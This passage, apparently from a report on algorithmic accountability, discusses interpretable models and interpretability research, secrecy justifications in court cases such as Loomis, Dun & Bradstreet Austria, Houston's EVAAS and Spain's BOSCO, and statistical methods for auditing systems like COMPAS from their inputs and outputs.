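where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a further rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, but mathematical shortcuts let the program find the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

Rudin proposes that the law could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require owners to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Even this would help examiners, who otherwise have little means of checking an owner's claim that the complexity is necessary. Kroll and colleagues do not want to forbid any type of model, but they agree that choosing one nobody can interpret is a design decision the owner is responsible for.

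The accuracy objection is stronger for images and text, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. For images, Rudin's answer is a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. To identify a sparrow, it compares the head and throat with those of known sparrows and adds up the similarities. So far these networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. Because the comparisons are part of the calculation, they are better than an explanation added later. But ordinary hidden layers still process the image before the comparison, so a viewer can see that two heads count as similar without knowing why.

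In another approach, a network first predicts human-named concepts, then bases its output on them. People can correct a concept and see how the output changes. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), about half of the experts' changes to concepts corrected errors. The experts made fewer changes over time, perhaps because they had come to understand the model, but participants also reported giving its predictions little weight.

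Text is harder because word order affects meaning. "I received the form, not the invitation" and "I received the invitation, not the form" contain the same words, so a points table that counts words gives them the same score, although only the first claimant has an excuse for missing the appointment. A model must use word order to distinguish them, which creates an enormous number of interactions in a letter of several hundred words.

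One compromise is to use a large model to extract facts from a text and leave the rest to written rules. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes a system by Prenosil and colleagues that combines the language model GPT-4 with rule-based software to extract clinical data, so that radiologists can oversee the process. A benefits office could process letters the same way. Its decision rules would be readable, but how the model extracted facts from the letters would remain opaque.

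### How far researchers can explain large models

Nobody has a readable substitute for a large language model, so researchers try to work out afterwards what training has produced. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this field, which they call mechanistic interpretability, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Its starting point, in their words, is that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

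One common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. If a probe can predict claimants' nationality from the activations of a benefits model, the network contains that information, but the information may not affect the decision. Activation patching is a stronger test. The researcher runs the model on two cases that differ in only one respect, copies some activations from one run into the other and checks whether the output changes. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* cites this as a way to reveal when a model relies too much on patients' demographic details in clinical predictions.

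Both tests require the researcher to suspect something in advance. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find what is in a network without knowing what to look for. Since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, researchers train a second network to rewrite the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name. By mid-2024, researchers could do this for models with billions of parameters. However, Barez and colleagues list several ways the method fails. Some features never become active, others are duplicates, and the features can change if researchers repeat the training from a different random start, so two examiners could get different lists from the same model.

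Researchers can often test whether a particular factor influences a large model, but they cannot yet fully explain how it reached a particular decision. Barez and colleagues list incompleteness and the difficulty of scaling up among the field's open problems, and say it is unclear whether current methods can catch the serious failures that tests of behaviour miss. They also warn that partial understanding can create false confidence. An examiner who finds one route by which a claimant's name affects the decision, and gets the owner to block it, cannot assume it was the only one.

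## Opacity that comes from secrecy

Even a simple points table is opaque to a claimant who is not allowed to see it. Burrell classes this as a separate form of opacity because a company or state creates it on purpose and could end it by disclosing the system. Owners give five main reasons for refusing: the system is a trade secret, the data are about other people, claimants would game the rules, attackers would exploit the code, and the agency's contract leaves it with nothing to disclose.

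No single reason covers a whole system. In the invented benefits office, the first four would apply to different parts:

| Part of the system | Possible reasons to keep it from the public |
|---|---|
| Claimants' files, past cases and the log | Privacy |
| Variables, parameters and threshold | Gaming, where the office cannot check an input; trade secrecy, if a company sells the model |
| Program code | Security; trade secrecy or copyright |
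| Error rates and other test results | Usually none, if the groups are too large to identify anyone |

Whether secrecy is justified also depends on who is asking. A newspaper can print a formula it receives, but a court expert or auditor under a duty of confidentiality cannot, so a reason for refusing the newspaper may not justify refusing the expert or auditor.

### Trade secrets

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) quotes the three conditions that EU law sets for a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A letter from the Texas Attorney General on an open-records dispute sets out that state's similar definition, which covers any formula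 or compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who do not know it.

The parameters of a commercial credit score can easily meet these conditions, since a competitor who had them could sell the same score. Other parts of a system meet them less well. People who fill in a form already know its questions, and an error rate shows customers how good a product is without helping a competitor build it. Agencies sometimes withhold such figures anyway. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American non-profit, asked for the results of validation tests of Fraudcaster, a tool for detecting benefits fraud. Feathers reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that some agencies ignored the request and others objected that the results were proprietary or confidential.

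Information can remain a trade secret after its holder shares it with a few people who must keep it confidential, as companies routinely do with their employees. Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason to require an examiner to sign a confidentiality agreement, but a poor reason to refuse access. Some risk remains, because penalizing an examiner for a leak does not make the information secret again.

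In the best-known American case, nobody in the courtroom could see the formula behind the defendant's risk scores. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to eluding an officer and no contest to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, relying partly on a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. Loomis suspected that COMPAS counted his sex against him, and he wanted to know how it weighed its inputs and calculated the score. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017), the court refused him this information because the developer considered it a trade secret.

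Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether using COMPAS violates due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, either because secrecy keeps defendants from challenging the tool's scientific validity or because the tool takes gender into account. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that all seven justices held that judges may consider the score within certain limits, and that the developer said he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing.

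The court allowed the formula to stay secret but ordered warnings about the tool. eDiscovery Daily reports that officials must tell sentencing judges, among other things, that how the tool weighs factors and determines scores has not been disclosed because it is proprietary. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The warning is accurate, but it doesn't help a judge correct a score. A judge who does not know how much a defendant's sex added to the score can only guess how far to discount it. An expert under a duty of confidentiality could have worked out the amount and told the court without publishing any of the weights.

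The European case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman in Austria, called CK in the court papers, a contract for €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit too weak. Under the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information, but the company claimed trade secrecy. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

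An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but the company sent CK nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she had received enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what she would need. The expert listed the data about her, the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the information was true.

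The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the GDPR. The EU court ruled in February 2025 that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. A complex formula alone would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The EU court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the benefits office could write to its 26-year-old claimant, "If you had missed no appointments, your score would have been 0.33 instead of 0.71, and we would not have investigated. With one missed appointment it would have been 0.52, and we would have."

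A letter like that reveals little of the formula, but the claimant has to trust that it is accurate, and CK had already received information that did not match the decision. The second part of the ruling helps by requiring a company that claims trade secrecy, or wants to protect other people's data, to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judges also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

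CK did not get the formula, since the case went back to the court in Vienna to weigh whether it should be disclosed. But the company can no longer settle the matter by calling the formula secret. A judge in CK's position would at least be able to ask an independent authority or court that has seen the material, whereas the sentencing judge in Wisconsin received only a warning that the material existed.

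### Contracts that shut out the customer

A public agency may be unable to disclose how a system works because it has never seen this itself. Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model licensed from the software company SAS. The model compares the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average. The software divides the result by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and puts any teacher below −2 in the lowest category. With a standard error of 2, a result of −4.02 gives −2.01 and the lowest rating, while −3.98 gives −1.99 and the next rating up.

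The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. A teachers' union and nine teachers sued, arguing that they could not challenge scores they had no way to check. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), SAS had refused to show its algorithms and software to the teachers or the district. The district had neither verified the scores nor hired anyone else to do so. It accepted that mistakes could happen but would not promptly correct an individual teacher's score. A correction would have required paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might have changed everyone else's scores.

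The judge compared the Houston teachers to two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed for drug use after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. An appeals court had overturned the dismissals because the samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and cross-examining the laboratory's director was not an adequate substitute. The teachers likewise could not repeat the calculation, although they had received a general description of the method.

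The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business. The judge agreed, but said that SAS's trade secrets did not allow the district to violate its employees' rights. If a public agency bases high-stakes employment decisions on a secret algorithm that makes a fair procedure impossible, the remedy is to stop the agency from using it and let the company keep its secret.

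The judge allowed the claim about unfair procedure to continue and dismissed the others, including the claim that the scores were irrational, because the Constitution permits governments to use blunt tools. The two sides then reached a settlement that did not tell teachers how the model worked. *Federal Suit Settlement*, by the teachers' union AFT, reports that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of these scores as long as teachers cannot independently test or challenge the scores, and paid $237,000 towards the legal costs.

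Houston's teachers did better than Loomis partly because their scores weighed more heavily in the decision. The Texas judge described the Wisconsin case as involving a tool that did not determine the sentence. The Houston school district's lawyers similarly argued that the score was one factor that a hearing officer might or might not consider, but the district's targets for removing low-scoring teachers made this hard to believe.

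A contract can block access to everything the supplier holds, even for the agency's own auditors. It is also the least persuasive of the five reasons for an agency to give, because the agency chose to sign it. Systems developed with outside firms don't have to be closed in this way. The consulting firm Accenture helped build Rotterdam's welfare model, but the city had the code and the model and was able to pass both on. An agency is in a much better position if it asks for the rights to hold and share these materials before it buys a system than if it asks after a teacher has sued.

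### Privacy and gaming

Privacy is a strong reason to withhold past cases, case files and logs, which may reveal a claimant's income, health or family life. Removing names often isn't enough, because a combination of age, neighbourhood and family size may identify someone. Privacy is not a reason to withhold the benefits office's five parameters, because nobody could use them to identify a past claimant. This is less clear for a large neural network, which can memorise fragments of its training data.

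Examiners sometimes need data about other people. The Houston judge concluded that a teacher could not verify one score without the data behind all of them, because the scores depended on one another. The list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted would also have contained information about other customers. Giving such data to every teacher or borrower who asks would be a serious intrusion, but much less so if they go only to a court or to an examiner who must keep them confidential. The Court of Justice chose this restricted disclosure for other people's data as well as for trade secrets.

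Welfare agencies often justify secrecy by the risk of gaming, arguing that fraudsters who know the rule will change their behaviour just enough to avoid an investigation. How serious this risk is depends on the variable. The invented formula uses age, which nobody can change. Claimants who learned that missed appointments raise the score might attend more appointments, which the office wants anyway. Someone might conceal a recent move, but the office could check that against other records. The argument is stronger for a rule such as "check every claim above €900", because a fraudster would claim €899.

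A variable that people can easily manipulate may also be a poor one. Rotterdam's model used 315 inputs, including how many times someone had emailed the city. If claimants had known this, they could have changed how often they wrote without becoming more or less honest. Secrecy would have protected the model from this manipulation, but it would also have kept people from asking why the city counted emails.

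The French family benefits offices publish their variables and multipliers, so they evidently consider the risk of gaming acceptable. If a model is no longer in use, there is little to game unless its replacement works in a similar way. The risk is also almost no reason to refuse access to an auditor who does not claim benefits and is not allowed to share the formula with claimants.

### Security and the BOSCO ruling

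A Spanish case tested the security argument alongside arguments based on intellectual property and privacy. It concerned BOSCO, a government computer program that decides who qualifies for an electricity discount for vulnerable consumers. An electricity company enters an applicant's details, the program returns a green or red flag, and the company has to follow it. The program gives no reasons when it finds an applicant ineligible.

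Civio, a non-profit that monitors public institutions, said the program wrongly refused widows and required large families to give a form of consent that the regulations did not mention. In 2018 Civio asked the responsible ministry for the program's specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council granted the request except for the code. Civio's case file, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, includes the functional analysis and use cases that the ministry then released. Civio went to court for the code and lost in 2021 and again on appeal in 2024.

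The official in charge of the ministry's computer systems had argued that an attacker who studied the code might find a "zero-day" flaw, one the defenders do not yet know about. Antivirus software and security patches would not protect against it. The attacker might reach the program's database, which records applicants' incomes and disabilities and whether they are victims of gender violence, and then try to enter other government databases. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre added that revealing source code makes the vulnerabilities in any program more severe.

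In September 2025, Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), a ruling by Spain's Supreme Court, overturned the earlier decisions. The judges accepted that the risk existed, but reasoned that if it exists for any program, treating it as sufficient reason to refuse access would make all public source code secret. They also noted that the transparency law requires the authorities to weigh the interests in each case. The ministry had not shown enough specific danger to outweigh the public's interest in checking whether poor households were receiving a discount they were legally entitled to.

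The judges added that publication can improve security, because outsiders may find flaws and officials will take more care if they expect their work to be read. They mentioned Radar COVID, the Spanish contact-tracing app, whose code the government had published. This argument is weaker than the first, because openness lets outsiders look for mistakes but doesn't ensure that they will find them, as the Heartbleed flaw showed.

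The court agreed that copyright covered the program. But copyright exists largely to let creators recover their investment, and the ministry had built BOSCO to carry out a public duty, not to compete in a market. The ministry could manage the remaining risk of misuse by, for example, forbidding Civio to distribute the code or having it sign an agreement limiting how it used the code, though the court's order imposed no such conditions. The court dismissed the privacy objection because the source code contained no applicants' data, but it considered the danger of a break-in as part of the security argument.

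The ministry had also argued that its description of how BOSCO worked should be enough. The court disagreed, because only the code would show exactly whether the program followed the law. The court gave this reason extra weight because Spain had no independent authority supervising such programs. As a fallback, Civio had asked for only the part of the code that determines the decision. This would have met much of the security concern, since an attacker learns little from a line that compares an applicant's income with a limit already printed in the regulations. The court did not need to limit its order to that part and ordered the government to hand over the code.

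By the end of 2025 the government had not done so, according to Civio's account of that year's work. Civio made enforcing the ruling one of its aims for 2026. In late August 2026 its English news page had no announcement of delivery, but this is weak evidence that none had taken place, because the newest item was nine months old.

### Freedom-of-information requests

Civio had used a freedom-of-information law, which lets members of the public request records from public bodies. Such laws generally do not cover private lenders, so CK had to rely on data protection law, which gave her a right to information about her own assessment but not to an audit of how the company scored everyone else.

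The largest attempt to obtain welfare models this way took two years. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how reporters sent more than 100 requests across a dozen countries for training data, models and code. They corresponded with authorities or appealed in almost every country, and in some, including Ireland, they had to pay fees. Authorities usually refused, saying that disclosure would increase fraud or that they had to protect proprietary technology.

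Of the dozens of cities the reporters contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. It also provided the list of variables, its own evaluations and its data scientists' handbook. It released the model after a year of negotiations and the prospect of a lawsuit. Officials sent the training data by accident, not realising that the source code of some charts contained it. The reporters thus ended up with white-box access and much outside-the-box material, but the city had not deliberately given them all of it. The accident also shows that worrying about privacy is reasonable, even if in this case the data went to people with a public purpose.

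The public learned how Rotterdam's model worked six years after the city introduced it in 2017. By then the city had stopped using it, so it was too late for anyone to use the findings to stop an investigation while the model was running. No one can say how typical Rotterdam is. It became the best-documented case because it was more open than other cities, and the systems that stayed secret could be better or worse.

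Winning a request for records does not guarantee receiving them. Civio counted 324 breaches of transparency rulings by Spain's central government between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 by regional and local authorities. Its own BOSCO case took almost seven years from the first complaint to the Supreme Court's decision. A journalist or non-profit can occasionally sustain that effort, but someone who has just lost a benefit needs an answer before the appeal deadline.

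### When disclosure exposes complexity

BOSCO is a favourable case for disclosure because its programmers were supposed to translate written legal conditions into code. A reader can compare the code with the law and look for missing or incorrect conditions. If the ministry had used a neural network instead, Civio could have tested it but not checked it line by line against the law.

Rotterdam's model, with 315 inputs and 500 decision trees, was closer to the neural network. Lighthouse Reports worked with the magazine *Wired* for six months to turn its findings into a series that readers could follow. A claimant given the same files by post would have had little chance of learning why the city had investigated her.

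It can be difficult to tell whether secrecy or complexity is making a system opaque. The teachers' expert in Houston had far more access to the code than any teacher, but still could not reproduce the scores. The many layers of calculation may have been one reason, and missing material may have been another. The expert also testified that the scores would remain a "black box" without SAS's equations, code, decision rules and assumptions.

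Complexity can make it hard to tell whether a system is still secret. Michigan introduced an automated system called MiDAS to detect unemployment fraud, and Feathers reports that it was wrong in 93% of cases. Ten years and several lawsuits later, Tony Paris, a lawyer for people it had accused, still did not know "if we've actually seen the formal algorithm". If MiDAS had used a points table, he could have recalculated a client's score and checked whether it matched.

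## Auditing with inputs and outputs only

An owner who keeps a system's formula secret can seldom hide its decisions, because the people affected receive them. An examiner with black-box access can study records of past decisions or submit queries and observe the results. The records show how the system treated real people, but they contain only the cases that happened to come up. Queries let the examiner choose the cases, without showing how often such cases occur.

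### ProPublica's study of COMPAS

The best-known audit of past decisions examined COMPAS, the risk score in the Loomis case. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters did it in 2016. They used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records to find out who had been arrested again.

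According to ProPublica's main story, COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, told the reporters roughly what went into the formula but withheld the calculations as proprietary. The reporters therefore had black-box access without queries, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* seems mistaken in saying that they had access to the model.

Several of the reporters' choices affected the result. They matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found wrong matches in 3.75% of a random sample of 400. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 or more, which the company labels medium or high, as "higher risk". They could follow 6,150 Black and white defendants for two years:

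| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again, but higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Arrested again, but low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Share of higher-risk people arrested again | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk score. The statistical parity difference is 0.59 − 0.35 = 0.24, and the average odds difference is about 0.21. When the reporters used a stricter cut-off and counted only scores of 8 or more as higher-risk, the false positive rate was still three times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

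### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe (later renamed Equivant) analysed the same data and, in its *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion that COMPAS was racially biased. It relied on the bottom row of the table, which shows that a higher-risk score was followed by a new arrest about equally often in both groups. This property, called predictive parity, means a judge could read a higher-risk score the same way whatever the defendant's race.

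Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were asking for things that COMPAS could not deliver together. For any group, the false positive rate (FPR) follows from three other quantities:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of higher-risk people who reoffend, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders with a low score. In the Florida data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a new score had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% in both groups, its false positive rate would be 1.04 × 0.67 × 0.65, or about 45%, for Black defendants, and 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.65, or about 28%, for white defendants. When PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the false positive rates can be equal only if the groups reoffend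 at the same rate or the score produces no false positives.

White-box access would not have settled this part of the dispute, because both sides had calculated correctly but disagreed about which kind of equality mattered. Chouldechova's answer is to look at how the scores affect people. Suppose a court detains higher-risk defendants 60 days longer than the rest. Among people who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would then spend on average about 13 days longer in detention than white defendants (60 days times the 0.21 gap in false positive rates). If a higher-risk score instead led to an offer of help, the same gap would be much less troubling.

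### The dispute over race and age

The error rates don't show whether COMPAS treats two otherwise similar people differently. To test this, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression that used race, sex, age, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge and later arrests to predict whether a defendant would get a medium or high score. Being Black multiplied the odds of such a score by about 1.6, which ProPublica reported as Black defendants being 45% more likely to get one.

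Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) objected in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that the regression had the wrong functional form. Race and age are correlated in the data, so if a regression misrepresents the effect of age, some of that effect can show up as an effect of race.

Rudin and colleagues used the scores to test how the score depends on age. According to the company's documentation, the score is a weighted sum in which only two things lower the result, the person's current age and their age at first arrest. People with no criminal history and nothing else that raises their score should therefore have the lowest score possible for their age, and these lowest scores should fall on a straight line when plotted against age. The plotted line was bent. Each year of age lowered the score by about 0.056 up to the age of 33, by 0.032 up to 50 and by 0.021 after that.

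They then subtracted this age curve from everyone's score and trained several models to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Adding race reduced the typical error of the most accurate method only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

This is a serious objection to the regression, though parts of it are uncertain. The age curve is based on about 100 people. Rudin and colleagues assumed that these people had the lowest possible values on every part of the questionnaire, but had none of their answers about work, education or drug use. They also describe ProPublica's regression as using a straight line for age, but the published version uses three age bands, which is still crude because it treats an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old alike. They acknowledge that nobody outside the company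 can verify their reconstruction.

The objection also does not change the error rates in the table. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age would be about as unfair by that standard. A large gap can therefore arise even when the formula does not include race, but a defendant wrongly placed in the higher-risk group may not find that a strong justification.

Rudin and colleagues count 137 inputs, but Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different study, says that the risk score uses only six and that most of the 137 are used to assess what help a person needs. If each of the six is a single answer, a 1% rate of typing errors would affect about 6% of scores, far fewer than the 73% of forms that Rudin calculated for 130 factors. But the documentation describes some inputs as scales that combine several answers, so more than 6% of scores may be affected.

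Other researchers had reused ProPublica's data many times before Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in how ProPublica had put together the two-year datasets. Barenstein found it by plotting defendants by the date of their assessment. Anyone who joins scores to outcomes from separate public records risks making a similar error.

### Small and incomplete records

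ProPublica had thousands of people in each group. Many examiners have far fewer, and Zaccour and colleagues tested what this does to an audit. They played both owner and auditor, so they knew the right answer. One dataset covered 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and the model predicted who would reoffend within three years. The other covered 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and the model predicted who had public health insurance. In each case the "owner" trained a model on 70% of the records, and the "auditor" used the rest to compare its treatment of racial groups. The researchers repeated this with 100 random splits, then made the auditor's data worse and observed how the result changed. They simulated three levels of access:

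| What the auditor receives | A real example | Result in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of right and wrong predictions for each group | The Dutch audit of childcare allowances | Reliable, even with some random noise added for privacy, unless the sample was small |
| Each person's record, with the model's output or a way to obtain it | ProPublica's study | Reliable with complete data on well over 1,000 people |
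| Each person's record and a description of the type of model, but no outputs | La Quadrature du Net's reconstruction of the French family benefits score in 2023 | As reliable for the same number of test cases, but the auditor needed many more records to rebuild the model first |

The most worrying result is that small samples can make a slight bias appear to run in the opposite direction. An owner could publish such a sample in good faith and mislead people about which group the system disadvantages. Reversals were very unlikely when the researchers made the model strongly biased, but small samples still gave poor estimates of the bias's strength.

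Gaps in the records also distorted the result. When the researchers deleted 1% of the values of the five most important variables, but only for the disadvantaged group, on average 72% of the auditor's estimates stayed within the range that complete data would have given. The figure was 25% when the auditor had to rebuild the model. Missing variables are a problem if the auditor has to run the records through the model to get its outputs. The insurance audit became unreliable without only two or three of the least important variables. Missing variables made strong bias look weaker.

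Synthetic records, which a program generates to resemble real people's records statistically, gave the worst results. Owners sometimes offer them to protect privacy. Records from all four generators the researchers tried understated the bias, and those from one, PrivBayes, made the model appear to treat groups equally however biased it was. For an examiner choosing between synthetic records and noisy counts, the counts are the better choice, at least for comparing groups.

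Auditing is easier in the simulations than it often is in practice, because the simulated auditor knows everyone's race and what actually happened to them, and outside auditors often know neither.

### Sending chosen queries

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form only after he had been denied parole. Rudin and colleagues recount that he couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. No collection of other people's records could have shown this, but a single query using his own form with that one answer corrected would have.

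Examiners often send queries in matched pairs, two cases that differ in one respect. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) compares this to how associations send testers of different backgrounds to nightclub doors. If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, one pair with different outcomes proves that the changed detail caused the difference. A chatbot's answers vary by chance, so the examiner has to send each version many times.

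The invented benefits office shows how the choice of pairs affects what an examiner learns. Suppose the office reveals only whether it would investigate, and the examiner tries claimants who have missed two appointments and recently moved (M = 2, A = 1):

| | Good command of the language (L = 0) | Weak command of the language (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or over | z = −0.9, no investigation | z = −0.3, no investigation |
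| Under 30 | z = −0.9, no investigation | z = 0.9, investigation |

The examiner sees the decisions but not the values of z. Changing a claimant's language skills from good to weak makes no difference to the decision if the claimant is over 30, but leads to an investigation if the claimant is under 30. An examiner who tested only older claimants would report that language made no difference to people in this situation. Adding a third missed appointment would reveal some effect, because an older claimant with weak language skills then reaches z = 0.5 while one with good skills stays at −0.1. But without testing claimants under 30, the examiner would still miss that weak language skills count three times as much for them.

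With up to four missed appointments, the system's four inputs have only 40 possible combinations, so an examiner can test it completely with 40 queries. With 17 yes/no inputs there would be 131,072 combinations, and with Rotterdam's 315 inputs the number would have 95 digits. When there are too many combinations to test, the examiner has to guess which ones matter, and a list of variables or a complaint from a claimant can help a great deal.

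Matched pairs detect only the direct use of a characteristic. If nationality is not an input, two claimants who differ only in nationality will always get the same decision, even though nationality may be closely related to an input such as command of the language. Records of real people can reveal disadvantages that arise indirectly in this way.

A test set is a fixed collection of cases for which the examiner knows the right answers. In a study cited by Le Merrer and colleagues, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using a set of faces balanced by gender and skin tone. Error rates were 8.1 to 20.6 percentage points higher for women than for men, and 11.8 to 19.2 points higher for darker than for lighter faces. A test set drawn from whatever photographs were easiest to find might have contained too few dark-skinned women to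 reveal the problem. Examiners can also use the same cases to compare several systems, or one system at different times.

Some systems respond to a person's history as well as to the latest request, so an isolated query is not enough. Examiners then create fake accounts, often called sock puppets, and have a program use them as a real person would. Two accounts might have the same age and address but different browsing histories. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a study of chatbots that faces this difficulty. The researchers were still working out how to analyse such varied answers rigorously.

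The legal position of these methods depends partly on where the inputs come from. Le Merrer and colleagues, who write mainly about French law, think an audit that checks a precise rule is the easiest to use in court, since the examiner only has to show the cases where the system broke it. But if the examiner took real people's CVs from the web without their consent, a judge might refuse to consider the results. Invented cases avoid that problem, although sending them may violate the platform's terms of service.

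### How many cases an audit needs

Two groups will rarely have exactly the same rate of investigation, even if the system treats them alike. Cen and Alur propose that examiners handle this as a hypothesis test, in which a presumption stands until the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. Suppose the law allows the rates for two groups to differ by at most η. The examiner calculates

g = |rate in group 1 − rate in group 2| − η

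and the system complies if the true value of g is zero or less. Under a presumption of compliance, the examiner reports a violation only if data like those observed would be very unlikely from a compliant system. The examiner decides in advance how unlikely. At the usual significance level of 5%, the test wrongly accuses at most one compliant system in 20. The examiner also has to state some assumptions, for example that the files are a random sample of all claimants.

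The presumption determines who loses when evidence is scarce. If an examiner presumes that a hiring tool is fair, the employer has a reason to release as little data as possible, since a small sample will rarely prove otherwise. If the examiner presumes that the tool is unfair, the employer has to supply enough data to show that it isn't. New York City requires its bias audits of hiring tools to have enough data for "statistically significant" results, but it doesn't specify the presumption. Cen and Alur point out that this requirement may be impossible to meet. A test can produce significant evidence only against its presumption, so an examiner who presumes fairness cannot obtain a significant result showing that a tool is fair.

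The number of cases depends mostly on the size of the difference. Suppose an office investigates 10% of one group and 15% of another, and η is zero. The examiner wants a significance level of 5% and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85] / (0.15 − 0.10)²

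where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. This comes to about 680 people per group, and even then the examiner will miss the difference one time in five. If the rates were 10% and 12.5%, the examiner would need about 2,500 per group. When a minority makes up 5% of claimants, an examiner has to draw about 13,600 files at random to find 680 of its members.

Examiners usually run more than one test, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If a system treats everyone alike and an examiner makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. An examiner who tests many groups therefore needs a stricter significance level for each test, which requires more data.

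Examiners often test whether a system ever does something unacceptable and find no instance. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random trials is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so after 1,000 trials without a failure, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. In an office that handles 100,000 cases a year, that could still mean up to about 300 failures a year.

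Le Merrer and colleagues give a bound of 1/n, which is too optimistic for this level of confidence, because a system that fails once in 1,000 cases completes 1,000 random trials without failing 37% of the time. Neither bound applies to cases that the examiner picked by hand. If 2% of claimants are under 30 with weak language skills, even a random sample of 50 will contain none of them 36% of the time, and a carelessly chosen sample could leave them out every time.

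### Explanations built from queries

A claimant usually wants to know why the system singled out their case. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, produce an explanation for a single decision by sending the system many altered versions of the case's input data.

LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") randomly changes the inputs of one case, records the system's decisions and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting versions close to the original more heavily. The weights in the sum are the explanation. The sum is a surrogate model, meaning a model the examiner studies in place of the system it imitates, but it is only meant to be accurate near that case.

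For the 26-year-old claimant whom the benefits office investigated, either good command of the language or being over 30 would have prevented the investigation. Missing one fewer appointment or staying at the same address would not have. LIME would therefore tend to give large weights to language and age and small weights to the rest. Because it changes the inputs at random, a second run can give somewhat different weights. The user also has to decide which inputs count as close to the claimant's, and this choice can change the explanation.

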